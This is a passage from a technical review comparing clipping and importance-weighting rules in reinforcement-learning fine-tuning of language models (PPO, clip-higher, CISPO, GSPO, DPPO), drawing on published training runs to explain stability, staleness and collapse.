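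The last row is the least well supported, because the developers of clip-higher and GSPO measured other things. The first three rows are enough to show that a rule can be looser in more than one way.

Clip-higher keeps every token that PPO keeps, at the same weight, and adds the rewarded tokens with ratios between 1.20 and 1.28. In the worked response, the only token it adds is "therefore". *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) treats DAPO's clip as an asymmetric version of PPO's heuristic limit on the ratio. Whether clip-higher enforces a trust region therefore depends on whether PPO does, and if it does, clip-higher's region is slightly larger.

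CISPO lets more tokens contribute to the update than PPO does, but it limits the weight of a penalized token more strictly. Whether it is looser than PPO overall depends on the batch.

Whether GSPO is looser or stricter than PPO depends on the response length and the bounds, because GSPO limits the average change across a response's tokens rather than the change at each one. Suppose that every possible 1,000-token response stayed within the published bounds. Each response's likelihood would change by a factor between 0.74 and 1.49. By the formula that gave 0.10 for PPO, at most 0.17 of the probability could then move between whole responses. PPO's 0.10 applies at every position separately, so after 1,000 positions the two policies could have almost no responses in common. GSPO is therefore far stricter on this measure at that length. For 10,000-token responses, however, GSPO's figure is 0.93,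 so it barely limits how much probability can move.

How loose GSPO is depends on its bounds as much as on the response's length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample settings for TRL, an open-source training library, that combine GSPO with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, 500 times Qwen's upper width. With that value, the clip would practically never act on a long response, and GSPO would be the loosest rule in the table apart from CISPO.

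### How the number of updates changes the answer

These results assume that the response came up late in the round, after its probabilities had moved. If it had been in the first mini-batch, every ratio would have been 1 and all the rules would have treated it the same way. The first mini-batch contains half the responses when a round has two updates, a quarter when it has four, and a sixteenth when it has sixteen, as in DAPO and MiniMax's experiments.

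More updates also change which tokens influence training most. *What are Key Factors* tracked gradients while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. When the policy was close to the old one, unlikely tokens had much larger gradients than likely ones. As the gap grew, the clip removed more of the unlikely tokens, and the likely ones came to contribute more. The worked response shows the same reversal, since "wait" has the strongest push of any token until PPO clips it.

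The paper uses this to explain a disagreement between two studies. Shenzhi Wang and colleagues improved training by updating only the tokens where the model was most uncertain, while Zhihe Yang and colleagues improved it by reducing the influence of unlikely tokens, which are often the same ones. Wang's group made 16 updates per round and Yang's made 2. According to the paper, unlikely tokens outweigh the rest at 2 updates, but at 16 the clip has already removed the most erratic of them. This explanation is plausible, though the two studies also differed in other ways.

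Dropping tokens shrinks the update and also changes its direction. The same paper compared the clipped gradient from stale data with the gradient from using all the samples in a single step. The two gradients were similar in size but pointed about 47 degrees apart. Part of that angle must come from the staleness itself, so clipping doesn't account for all of it.

Two experiments varied how much the data was reused. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained models with about a billion parameters on grade-school math and made 32 updates from each batch of 256 responses. An on-policy reference run reached 52.6%.

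| Treatment of stale data | Accuracy, two seeds |
|---|---|
| PPO-style clip, ε = 0.2 | 53.8%, 52.1% |
| GSPO | 52.3%, 53.1% |
| No correction | 48.1%, 49.1% |
| Token ratio without a clip | 48.0%, 46.3% |

The PPO-style clip and GSPO did equally well even though they limit very different things, so at this scale having some limit mattered more than which one. Using the ratio without clipping did no better than ignoring the staleness, presumably because a few tokens with extreme ratios outweighed the others. The experiment didn't include CISPO, so it doesn't show whether capping the weight is enough.

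*What are Key Factors* tested CISPO and DAPO at 2 and 16 updates per round. On the Countdown number game, going from 2 updates to 16 cut a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 74.3% to 55.1% with CISPO, while DAPO's rose from 73.3% to 74.4%. The paper attributes CISPO's drop to its missing cutoff, which is consistent with the rule. But on six math benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter model, both methods fell by similar amounts, CISPO from an average of 37.9% to 35.5% and DAPO from 38.7% to 36.0%, so the cutoff didn't make DAPO more resistant to staleness there. The missing cutoff seems to be a risk for CISPO on some tasks but not others.

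With one update per round, the recipes in principle differ only in how they average over tokens and responses. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) removes the minimum and the clip from GRPO's objective in that case.

In practice the two engines still give slightly different probabilities for the same token, which affects the ratio if the software divides by the inference engine's probabilities. Suppose the inference engine sampled "wait" at 0.0100 and the training engine, with identical weights, gives it 0.0125. The ratio is 1.25 before any update, so if the response is correct, PPO drops the token from the update, while clip-higher keeps it. Qi and colleagues found that this noise in the ratio is large for unlikely tokens, even though the probability mass involved is small.

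The choice of denominator can also determine whether PPO drops a token later in the round. Suppose the inference engine gave "therefore" a probability of 0.60, but the training engine computes 0.64 for the old policy. With the current probability at 0.75, the ratio is 1.25 if PPO divides by 0.60, so it drops the token, but 1.17 if it divides by 0.64, so it keeps it. In their December 2025 recipe, Zheng and colleagues use the ratio based on the training engine to decide whether to drop a token, and the ratio based on the inference engine to set its weight, with a cap of 5.

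Asynchronous systems have no fully on-policy first update, because one response can mix tokens from different old policies. Khatri and colleagues chose a setup in which the training machines may run at most eight steps ahead of the sampling machines. PPO, clip-higher and CISPO still compare each token with the policy that sampled it. GSPO averages over tokens of different ages, so older tokens at the start of a response can cause it to exclude newer tokens at the end from the update.

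## Training runs with and without the limit: scores, sensitivity and collapse

We need training runs, not just arithmetic on a single response, to find out how often tokens move far enough for the rules to differ and how much harm follows when a rule lets them through. Several groups have trained models with the limit tightened, widened or removed while keeping most of the recipe fixed. Some of their results show how good a model gets when training goes well, and others show whether training collapses, as it does in many runs. In a collapse, the reward falls sharply and doesn't recover.

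### A fitted ceiling for each loss

In October 2025 Khatri and colleagues, many of them at Meta, published experiments that had used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour). They wanted to know which choices would still pay off after far more training than anyone can afford for every variant. For each run they fitted a curve to the early results and extrapolated it:

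$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, and $R_C$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours. $A$ is the ceiling the pass rate approaches, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain. $B$ sets how steeply the pass rate climbs, and the team treats $B$ as the run's efficiency. They measured the pass rate every 100 steps on 1,000 math problems kept out of training, with 16 answers to each.

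For the standard ScaleRL run, the fit gives a ceiling of 0.61, a $B$ of 1.92 and a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours. A run with these values makes about 70% of its gain by 4,000 GPU-hours and 97% by 16,000. When the team repeated the run three times, the fitted ceilings varied by at most ±0.015, so the team treats differences below 0.02 as noise.

The ScaleRL team compared losses on a dense model with 8 billion parameters. They started from a baseline recipe that used DAPO's clip and replaced only the loss. Both CISPO and GSPO raised the performance ceiling by a wide margin. CISPO finished slightly ahead of GSPO, and the team chose it for ScaleRL.

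These runs were fairly short. The team budgeted 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours for most tests of this kind, partly because the baseline became unstable after about 3,500, when more than a tenth of its answers were hitting the length limit. DAPO with an upper bound of 1.26 lasted to about 5,000 GPU-hours and CISPO to about 7,000. The fitted ceilings therefore come from runs that may have had a quarter of their gain still to make, and the fits for the weaker recipes had the least data.

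### How much the settings matter

DAPO's fitted ceiling depends on the upper bound. This surprised the team, because most settings they tried changed only how fast a run approached its ceiling. Any comparison with DAPO therefore also depends on the bound used. For their reproduction of the full DAPO recipe, the team chose 1.26, slightly below DAPO's own 1.28.

CISPO was much less sensitive to the choice of cap. The team couldn't tell apart the results from caps of 4, 5 and 8, and they list this robustness among their reasons for preferring CISPO.

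The two tests aren't quite equivalent, though. DAPO's bound lies at a ratio that many tokens reach, while a ratio of 4 is probably rare in a run whose data never gets very stale. If almost no tokens reach 4, the three caps produce nearly the same update, and CISPO is close to importance sampling with no cap. A cap near 1 would affect many more tokens. *Reuse your FLOPs* used a cap of 1.01, and these runs are no evidence that it would behave like a cap of 4.

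On the 8-billion-parameter model, GSPO didn't work well with the widths of a few ten-thousandths that its developers at Qwen had published. It worked well with widths of 0.004 or 0.005, and the exact value hardly mattered once the order of magnitude was right. For a 10,000-token answer, Qwen's upper bound lets the likelihood of the whole answer grow 55-fold, while an upper bound of 1.004 lets it grow by a factor of about $10^{17}$. The limit that worked well here would therefore rarely have acted on a long answer.

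GSPO was also the least dependable of the three. Several of its runs diverged partway through training. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the team could recover by restarting from an earlier checkpoint, but this didn't help on Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta. That result conflicts with GSPO's main selling point, which was stability on mixture-of-experts models. The team looked for a bug in their code and found none. Their printed formula for GSPO's ratio leaves out the exponent of one over the answer's length. This is probably shorthand, because bounds of 0.004 on the full ratio would have dropped about half of all long answers and given the others very uneven weights.

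### Putting DAPO's loss back

After choosing the best option for each part of the ScaleRL recipe, Khatri and colleagues returned one part at a time to its baseline version and trained each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours, about eight days on their 80 GPUs. When they replaced CISPO with DAPO's loss, the ceiling stayed within the 0.02 margin, and CISPO's large advantage from the first comparison disappeared.

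The variants still differed in efficiency. With the ceiling fixed at the same value for all of them, $B$ was 2.01 for CISPO and 1.77 for DAPO. If both runs had the same midpoint, DAPO would need about 16% more compute to reach 90% of the gain. That difference matters on an expensive run, but it is a much smaller advantage than a higher ceiling would be.

Both findings can hold because the two tests differed in numerical precision as well as in the loss. The baseline computed the model's output layer at lower precision, while ScaleRL computes it in 32-bit arithmetic in both the training and the inference engine. At lower precision, rounding noise alone can push the ratio of a token in a correct answer to 1.3, and DAPO's clip then drops that token from the update. CISPO keeps it with a weight of 1.3, which does little harm.

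Higher precision and a more tolerant loss partly solve the same problem, so once either is in place, the other has less left to fix. The baseline's ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when the team added the 32-bit output layer and changed nothing else. The leave-one-out runs fit this explanation, since removing the 32-bit layer from the finished recipe also made little difference on the dense model. Removing one part at a time will make both remedies look unnecessary, even if removing them together would hurt performance.

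Khatri and colleagues give roughly the same account. They keep CISPO because it is more efficient and less sensitive to its settings, but accept that a carefully tuned DAPO loss can reach a similar ceiling. ScaleRL also filters out problems the model learns nothing from and limits answer length more effectively, and either change may have helped DAPO's loss close the gap with CISPO. The experiments don't show how much each contributed.

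### Removing the clip on a mixture-of-experts model

Zheng and colleagues tested the clip more directly in the Qwen runs they published in December 2025. They used 1,024 answers for every update and varied how many they sampled at once, so that each round of sampling supplied enough answers for one, two, four or eight updates. Each update of the 30-billion-parameter model took five to six GPU-hours.

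With one update per round, the importance-weighted policy gradient without a clip was the most stable method and gave the best scores. With two or four updates per round, removing either the clip or routing replay made training collapse early and lowered the run's best score.

One of these variants kept routing replay and removed only the clip. Since the recipe also capped each token's weight at 5, this variant was nearly identical to CISPO. The team notes the connection in an appendix and names CISPO's missing clip as a possible source of instability. CISPO's developers had compared their rule with DAPO's on a dense model, so this is an important test of CISPO in the setting where ratios are noisiest.

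With more staleness, even runs with both the clip and R2 routing replay collapsed. Only runs with R3, which copies the inference engine's choice of experts, remained stable.

Zheng and colleagues tracked the KL divergence between their 8-bit sampling engine and 16-bit training engine throughout, because a sharp rise often accompanies a collapse. A developer whose engines match more closely might be able to train for longer without the clip before a collapse.

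Among the runs that stayed stable, the number of updates per round made little difference to the best score, which agrees with Khatri and colleagues' leave-one-out result. The choice of limit seems to matter a great deal for whether a run collapses and much less for how good the final model is.

### A test with only solvable problems

Qi and colleagues trained a dense model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 math problems that it could already solve at least some of the time. A sound algorithm should eventually train the model to solve all of them, so the difficulty of the problems would not explain a collapse. In each round, the researchers sampled eight answers to each of 64 problems and made four updates. They used 16-bit arithmetic to expose numerical weaknesses.

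They described every method by its mask and its cap on the weights.

| Method | Mask | Cap on the weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with importance weights | None | None | Collapsed |
| CISPO | None | 3 | Collapsed sooner |
| MiniRL (Zheng and colleagues' rule) | PPO's, based on recomputed probabilities | None | Collapsed |
| MiniRL with capped weights | PPO's, based on recomputed probabilities | 3 | Collapsed sooner |
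| DPPO (Qi and colleagues' rule) | Based on the change in the distribution | None | Stable, with nearly perfect reward |

The first two rows show that a limit can matter even when the learning rate is tiny. Learning rates for language models are often around one millionth, which might seem to move the policy too little in each round to need a limit. In this test, the disagreement between the training and inference engines kept growing until the reward collapsed.

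Capping the weights made things worse, which is more surprising because capping should reduce noise. Qi and colleagues suggest that the cap mostly affects rare tokens, so it systematically weakens what the model learns from them. Another possibility, which they don't test, is that the cap removes most of the correction for tokens from wrong answers that have become much more likely. Either way, the result conflicts with the usual view of capping as a harmless safety measure. But it comes from one small model, and Khatri and colleagues saw no difference between their larger caps.

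### Which probabilities the limit should use

MiniRL's collapse is relevant to the choice of the ratio's denominator. Qi and colleagues argue that the limit must use probabilities from the engine that sampled the answers, not those recomputed in the training engine.

Suppose the inference engine gave a token in a wrong answer a probability of 0.90, the training engine computes 0.60 for it with the same weights, and updates have since lowered that to 0.50. The recomputed ratio is 0.50/0.60 = 0.83, which is inside PPO's bounds, so training keeps pushing the token down. If the ratio uses the inference engine's probability instead, it is 0.50/0.90 = 0.56, and the clip drops the token. The recomputed ratio limits only the change since the round began. It leaves out the gap between the engines at the start of the round and doesn't stop that gap from growing over many rounds.

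To check this, they took the KL version of their own stable method and changed only the denominator, from the sampler's probabilities to recomputed ones. The mismatch grew and the reward collapsed. Using the sampler's probabilities also makes recomputing unnecessary, which they estimate saves about a quarter of the training compute.

This is good evidence for their setup, but it doesn't hold in general. Zheng and colleagues clipped with recomputed probabilities, and their runs stayed stable once they had suitable routing replay. Reusing the experts chosen by the inference engine reduces the mismatch itself, so there is less of it that the clip fails to catch. Zheng and colleagues also averaged each update over 1,024 answers, compared with 128 in the small test.

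### The few updates that do the damage

Qi and colleagues next asked which updates cause the collapse. They started from the unstable policy gradient without a mask and added the weakest mask that would stabilize it. This mask dropped a token only if it came from a wrong answer and its probability had fallen by at least 0.5 since sampling. A mask that required a fall of 0.8 did not stabilize training, and neither did one that measured the fall of 0.5 from recomputed probabilities.

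At most 0.5% of updates to individual tokens were of this kind, and their share rose and fell with the instability of the reward. The authors suggest that heavily penalizing a token to which the model assigns high probability can damage knowledge the model uses elsewhere. This explanation is conjecture, but the rescue was a controlled intervention, which is much better evidence than a correlation.

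The finding helps show what PPO's clip contributes. If a token's probability falls by 0.5 or more, its ratio can't be above 0.5, so PPO's lower bound of 0.8 would have dropped all of these updates, provided the ratio uses the sampler's probabilities. Clip-higher keeps that bound. CISPO removes it and relies on the shrinking ratio to reduce each update's weight, but a token that has gone from 0.90 to 0.40 still has a weight of 0.44.

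Under GSPO, the same fall lowers the sequence ratio of a 1,000-token answer to 0.9992 if nothing else in the answer has changed. Qwen's published bounds would discard that answer, but bounds ten times as wide would keep it. The published bounds would also keep a 10,000-token answer with the same fall. This sensitivity might be related to the divergent GSPO runs that Khatri and colleagues couldn't explain, although they don't report the measurements needed to check.

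In the worked response, the probability of "equals" fell from 0.99 to 0.80, a much smaller drop than this threshold. A mask at 0.5 would have let the fall continue, and training with that mask was stable. So falls of this size, which PPO's clip also allows, are not enough by themselves to destabilize training, at least in this test.

In a related diagnosis, Karaman and colleagues attribute part of CISPO's instability to applying the same weight limits to right and wrong answers, even though the two kinds of update behave very differently. If the main danger is penalizing likely tokens, a developer could restore PPO's mask for wrong answers only and keep CISPO's treatment of right ones. MiniMax's unified formula allows this combination.

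### Clipping without weighting

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested PPO's mask and ratio weights separately. It compared GRPO with a version that keeps PPO's mask but gives every remaining token a weight of 1, and with a plain policy gradient with neither mask nor weights.

Their main test trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school math with data of varying age. In one setting, every batch came from a policy between 8 and 23 updates old. The versions with the mask performed almost identically whether or not they used the ratio as a weight, while the plain policy gradient collapsed. Results were similar for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learning to use software tools.

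Their theory gives one reason why the weights might be unnecessary. Suppose each step maximizes reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy. In the best solution, the difference between any two answers' log-probability gains is proportional to the difference between their rewards. Taking one gradient step on the squared error in this condition gives the ordinary policy gradient, with the group's mean reward as the baseline. The derivation doesn't require the answers to come from the current policy.

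The plain gradient doesn't necessarily end up in the right place, and the paper gives a simple counterexample. Three possible answers have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the old policy gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The mean reward is 0.58. Multiplying each answer's probability by its reward minus the mean gives the average push on that answer.

| Reward | Old probability | Average push without weights |
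|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | −0.174 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.132 |
| 1 | 0.1 | +0.042 |

The second answer gets three times the push of the best one only because the old policy sampled it more often. If training continues on the same data, the policy settles on the second answer. Importance weights would eventually correct this. Once the three answers have probabilities of 0.01, 0.90 and 0.09, the mean reward is 0.81, and the correctly weighted update pushes the third answer up and the second down.

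A clip stops the process long before that point. In this example, it would drop the second answer once its probability passed 0.72, and fresh samples would replace the old ones. While the ratios stay between 0.8 and 1.2, multiplying by them changes little, which explains why the weights hardly matter as long as a clip is in place. This fits the earlier result in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, where token ratios without a clip did no better than no correction at all.

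Zheng and colleagues' finding that training collapses without importance weights is compatible with Yao and colleagues' result, because the two groups studied different ratios. Zheng and colleagues trained on fresh answers and used the weights to correct for a large numerical mismatch between the engines. Yao and colleagues tested the correction for stale data.

The clip in these experiments could also be much wider than usual. With a lower bound of 0.4 and an upper bound of 3, training without weights went faster and stayed stable in every setting except one, where the model learned only from answers the starting policy had written. If those bounds held for the whole vocabulary, up to 0.46 of the probability mass could move at one position, compared with 0.10 under PPO's usual setting. So on these tasks, having a limit mattered much more than how tight it was.

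Yao and colleagues predict that GSPO's sequence ratio is also unnecessary as a weight, and their preliminary results support this. One would expect this result because GSPO's weights are close to 1.

CISPO keeps the weight and drops the clip, which is the opposite of what these results support. But the experiment isn't direct evidence against CISPO, because the run that collapsed had no weights. CISPO's ratio weakens the updates on penalized tokens as those tokens become less likely, and nothing did this in the collapsed run.

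### Mixture-of-experts comparisons from 2026

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO, GSPO and routing replay on three mixture-of-experts models in *PR²*. They were promoting their own method, so their figures for the other three are more useful here. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The benchmarks differ between models, so only scores for the same model are comparable.

| Model | Updates per round | GRPO | GSPO | GRPO with routing replay |
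|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 2 | 34.7 | 35.8 | 37.6 |
| | 4 | 30.6 | 36.5 | 33.2 |
| | 8 | 30.3 | 33.2 | 33.7 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 2 | 61.7 | 66.3 | 67.7 |
| | 4 | 49.3 | 50.3 | 61.5 |
| | 8 | 48.8 | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 2 | 47.3 | 47.1 | 46.7 |
| | 4 | 46.3 | 47.6 | 47.3 |
| | 8 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 47.4 |

GSPO scored higher than plain GRPO in eight of the nine comparisons. It beat GRPO with routing replay in four and lost in five. This is reasonable support for Qwen's original claim that GSPO doesn't need routing replay, because GSPO did about as well without it as GRPO did with it. GSPO also did better against plain GRPO here than on dense models, where the two usually scored within two points of each other.

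All three scored 13 to 18 points lower on Moonlight when staleness rose from two updates to eight. The team's method predicts which experts the model will soon select and replays those. On the Qwen model it beat all three alternatives by at least eight points at every level of staleness, though on OLMoE its lead was usually under half a point. If the Qwen result holds up elsewhere, the choice of experts may matter more for these models than the form of the ratio.

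That comparison leaves out CISPO, but *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* tested it on dense models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. On average, CISPO scored 6.0% lower with 16 updates per round than with 2, while DAPO scored 1.2% lower. CISPO's steep drop on the Countdown game probably accounts for much of that difference, since the two methods' scores fell by similar amounts on the math benchmarks.

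### Drift from the starting model

None of these limits restricts the total drift from the starting model over hundreds of rounds, and a looser limit could let the model drift faster.

*ARLArena* (2026) compared several rules on agent tasks, which require a model to take a series of actions. CISPO and SAPO, which are more tolerant of large ratios, improved quickly at first and moved further from the reference model than GRPO and GSPO did. Both then collapsed at around step 130. GSPO improved more gradually, its KL divergence stayed steady, and it finished 13.3% above GRPO on average. The team tried to make CISPO and SAPO more stable by adding a mask that acts on whole sequences.

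CISPO led early and then collapsed, so it would have won a shorter comparison. In MiniMax's own test, CISPO matched DAPO in half the steps, and a reader of that result would want to know what happened later in training.

Drift and collapse occurred together here, but drift may not be the cause, since larger updates would produce a faster start, a greater distance from the reference model and a higher risk of collapse. A model can also learn more without drifting further. Yao and colleagues got higher rewards than GRPO on a set of math problems by giving extra weight to high-scoring answers, and their model ended up about as far from its starting point as GRPO's did.

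### CISPO's long run and its collapses

The best evidence for CISPO is the run that Khatri and colleagues extended to 100,000 GPU-hours. They trained the dense 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps, and its pass rate closely followed a curve they had fitted to the first half of the run. A second run, on Llama 4 Scout, lasted 50,000 GPU-hours and was also stable. Any explanation of CISPO's failures elsewhere has to be consistent with these two runs.

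| Run | Model | Precision | Staleness | Cap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | 8B dense, and Llama 4 Scout | 32-bit output layer | At most 8 steps | 4, 5 and 8 equally good | Stable for over 7,000 steps |
| Zheng and colleagues, replay but no clip | 30B mixture of experts | 8-bit sampling, 16-bit training | 2 or 4 updates per round | 5 | Collapsed |
| Qi and colleagues, solvable problems | 1.5B dense | 16-bit | 4 updates per round | 3 | Collapsed |

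Qi and colleagues also ran CISPO as a baseline in their larger experiments, with a cap of 5. Training collapsed suddenly and completely on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model without routing replay, with eight updates per round. On a dense 8-billion-parameter model with four updates per round, scores declined gradually, most clearly on AIME 2025.

Neither the cap nor the type of model separates the stable runs from the others. Both groups include runs with a cap of 5. Scout, a mixture of experts, trained without trouble, while a small dense model collapsed. MiniMax-M1, another large mixture of experts, also trained successfully with CISPO.

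Numerical precision is a more plausible explanation. MiniMax raised the precision of the output layer, as did Khatri and colleagues, whereas Zheng and colleagues deliberately made the mismatch large. On Scout, the 32-bit output layer clearly improved the results. But when Khatri and colleagues removed it from the recipe for the dense model, CISPO still trained for 16,000 GPU-hours and approached about the same ceiling. Precision may well explain the difference between the mixture-of-experts runs, but it can't be the whole reason the dense run was stable.

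The stable runs didn't have fresher data than the others, measured in steps. Their data could be eight steps old, while in a round of four updates no answer is more than three updates old. But their steps were probably smaller. Khatri and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000005, half the rate Qi and colleagues used for the two larger runs. With an optimizer such as AdamW, which rescales the gradient, the learning rate largely determines how far each update moves the weights. Khatri and colleagues also averaged each update over 768 answers, and over 2,048 in the longest run, compared with 128 in the test on solvable problems. Larger batches give less noisy updates, though Zheng and colleagues' 1,024 answers per update didn't keep their run stable.

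Khatri and colleagues also use an asynchronous setup, in which the sampling machines receive new weights as soon as an update finishes. They credit this with keeping training closer to on-policy than a schedule that samples a large batch and then works through it. Fresh data and small steps also limit how far the policy moves, so a developer who uses them has less need for a clip.

The choice of problems may also have played a part. ScaleRL permanently drops a problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time. Qi and colleagues kept easy problems in their test because the aim was to solve all of them. When seven of eight answers to a problem are right, with rewards of 1 and 0, each right answer has an advantage of 0.125 and the wrong one has −0.875. The wrong answer therefore produces a strong update, even though an increasingly confident model considers most of its tokens likely.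 Qi and colleagues found that updates under these conditions can be damaging. None of these experiments varied the choice of problems separately under CISPO, so this remains a guess.

Clipped runs have also failed. Khatri and colleagues ran a version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe with both clipping bounds at the usual 0.2, and it became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours as more of its answers hit the length limit. When Qi and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts base model, GRPO with clip-higher lasted longer than CISPO, but it collapsed on a version of the model that had already learned to reason at length.

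## Limits on the change in the distribution instead of the ratio

Qi and colleagues trace much of this instability to the ratio. In their main example, one token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 and another's falls from 0.99 to 0.80, like that of "equals" in the worked response. The rare token has a ratio of 100, so PPO drops it from the update if the answer was right, although its probability rose by less than 0.01. The common token's probability fell by 0.19, but its ratio stays within PPO's bounds.

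They argue that the ratio may be good enough when there are few possible actions, but not for a vocabulary with a long tail of unlikely tokens. Such tokens come up often. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* found that 7.8% of the tokens Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base sampled had a probability of 0.01 or less.

### DPPO's mask

Qi and colleagues' alternative is Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which they presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. It keeps PPO's gradient and changes the test for dropping a token. At each position the software estimates $D$, the divergence between the old and new next-token distributions, and applies the mask

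$$M = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat A > 0,\ \rho > 1 \text{ and } D > \delta,\\ 0 & \text{if } \hat A < 0,\ \rho < 1 \text{ and } D > \delta,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Replacing $D$ with $|\rho-1|$ recovers PPO's mask. DPPO uses the ratio only to check whether the token's probability has already moved in the direction the advantage pushes it. As in PPO, a token whose probability is being pushed back toward its old value always keeps its gradient, and the mask acts only after the policy has crossed the limit.

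Computing $D$ exactly requires both policies' full distributions at every position. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a 10,000-token answer involves a billion probabilities per policy. DPPO therefore groups tokens before measuring the divergence.

The binary approximation has two groups, the sampled token and everything else. If the sampled token's probability goes from $p$ to $q$,

$$D_{\text{TV}}^{\text{bin}} = |q-p|, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}^{\text{bin}} = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

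This adds almost no computation, because training already computes $p$ and $q$. For the fall from 0.99 to 0.80, the TV is 0.19 and the KL divergence is 0.18. For the rise from 0.0001 to 0.01, both are about 0.01.

The top-K approximation tracks the $K$ most likely tokens under the old policy, plus the sampled token, and puts the rest of the vocabulary into one group called "other". With $S$ for this reduced set,

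$$D_{\text{TV}}^{\text{top-}K} = \tfrac12\sum_{a\in S}|p_a-q_a|, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}^{\text{top-}K} = \sum_{a\in S} p_a\ln\frac{p_a}{q_a}.$$

Qi and colleagues set $K$ to 20, the most that the inference engine vLLM returns per position.

Both approximations are lower bounds on the true divergence, by the triangle inequality for TV and the log-sum inequality for KL. Grouping tokens can hide changes in their individual probabilities. For example, if one token in a group gains 0.1 and another loses 0.1, the group's total stays the same. An approximate mask can therefore keep a token that the exact mask would drop, but never the reverse.

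For top-K TV, the error is at most the average of the old and new probability in the "other" group. In one of Qi and colleagues' runs, the top 20 tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps, so the error was well under 0.01 on average. The binary version's error can be much larger. In the earlier example where "so" stays at 0.5 while "wait" loses 0.3 to "but", sampling "so" gives a binary TV of zero and a top-K TV of 0.3.

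Even so, the two approximations performed about equally well when Qi and colleagues compared them on the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The shifts that the binary version misses may be rare, or it may detect them through other samples from similar positions.

### Tighter or looser than PPO

The choice of divergence and threshold determines whether DPPO loosens the limit on rare tokens and tightens it on common ones, as it is usually said to. Qi and colleagues used a KL threshold of 0.05 throughout. For TV, they used 0.15 in the test on 1,460 solvable problems and in one large run, and 0.2 in the other large runs. The table applies these thresholds to the three tokens from the worked response and gives the probability at which each rule stops pushing them further.

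| Rule | "wait", rising from 0.01 | "therefore", rising from 0.60 | "equals", falling from 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Clip-higher, upper bound 1.28 | 0.0128 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| DPPO, binary TV, δ = 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| DPPO, binary TV, δ = 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| DPPO, binary KL, δ = 0.05 | 0.078 | 0.745 | 0.92 |

All the DPPO versions give "wait" far more room than clip-higher does. But with a TV threshold of 0.2, DPPO drops no token that PPO would keep, because PPO's clip acts once a probability has changed by a fifth of its old value, which is never more than 0.2. This threshold even allows the fall from 0.99 to 0.80, the paper's own example of a dangerous change. It is stricter than clip-higher only on rewarded tokens whose probability starts between about 0.71 and 0.80, where its upper limit is lower by less than 0.02.

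The KL version fits the usual description much better. It lets "wait" become almost eight times as likely, but stops pushing "equals" down after a fall of 0.07.

The binary limits are also looser than PPO's in the worst case. Suppose the old policy divides its probability evenly among five tokens and the new policy divides it evenly among five others. No token's probability changes by more than 0.2, but the TV is 1. If PPO's usual bounds held for the whole vocabulary, the TV could not exceed 0.10. Top-K TV would detect the shift, but a threshold of 0.2 is still 200 times the limit required by the finite-answer theory to guarantee improvement on 1,000 tokens. DPPO's measure is closer than PPO's ratio to the quantity in the theory, but DPPO comes no closer to meeting the conditions for the guarantee.

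### The large runs

Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with clip-higher GRPO and CISPO in five settings, using about 13,000 of DAPO's math problems. Three settings trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base: one with R3 routing replay, one without it, and one with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. The other two settings used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had already learned to reason at length, and the dense Qwen3-8B-Base. Each round made four updates to the dense model and eight to the others. Clip-higher had bounds of 0.8 and 1.27, and every method capped its weights at 5.

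DPPO trained stably in all five settings. It learned faster than clip-higher and ended with higher scores on AIME 2024 and 2025, while the baselines collapsed as described earlier. DPPO without routing replay also beat both baselines with it. Adding replay improved DPPO further, so matching the experts still helps with a better mask.

DPPO was also less sensitive to its settings than clip-higher. On the 30-billion-parameter base model, TV thresholds from 0.10 to 0.20 gave similar results, as did KL thresholds from 0.05 to 0.15. Clip-higher's results varied more with its upper bound, and every DPPO setting beat it.

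These are large differences, but the comparison may understate how well clip-higher can perform. All the methods took their old probabilities from the inference engine, so numerical noise could push rare tokens past clip-higher's bounds even at the first update. Qi and colleagues had a good reason for this choice, because limits based on recomputed probabilities failed in their smaller test. Still, a clip-higher baseline with recomputed probabilities and suitable routing replay would have made the comparison fairer. The paper's training curves also don't show how much results vary across random seeds.

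The thresholds also complicate the paper's explanation. The TV version with a threshold of 0.2 was more stable than clip-higher even though it was looser on nearly every token, so its stability can't come from tighter limits on common tokens. A more likely reason is that it no longer drops rare tokens over small changes in probability, whether the answer is right or wrong. This fits the earlier experiment, where removing both bounds for rare tokens worked better than removing only one. Clip-higher loosens only the upper bound, and its entropy became excessively high in all five settings.

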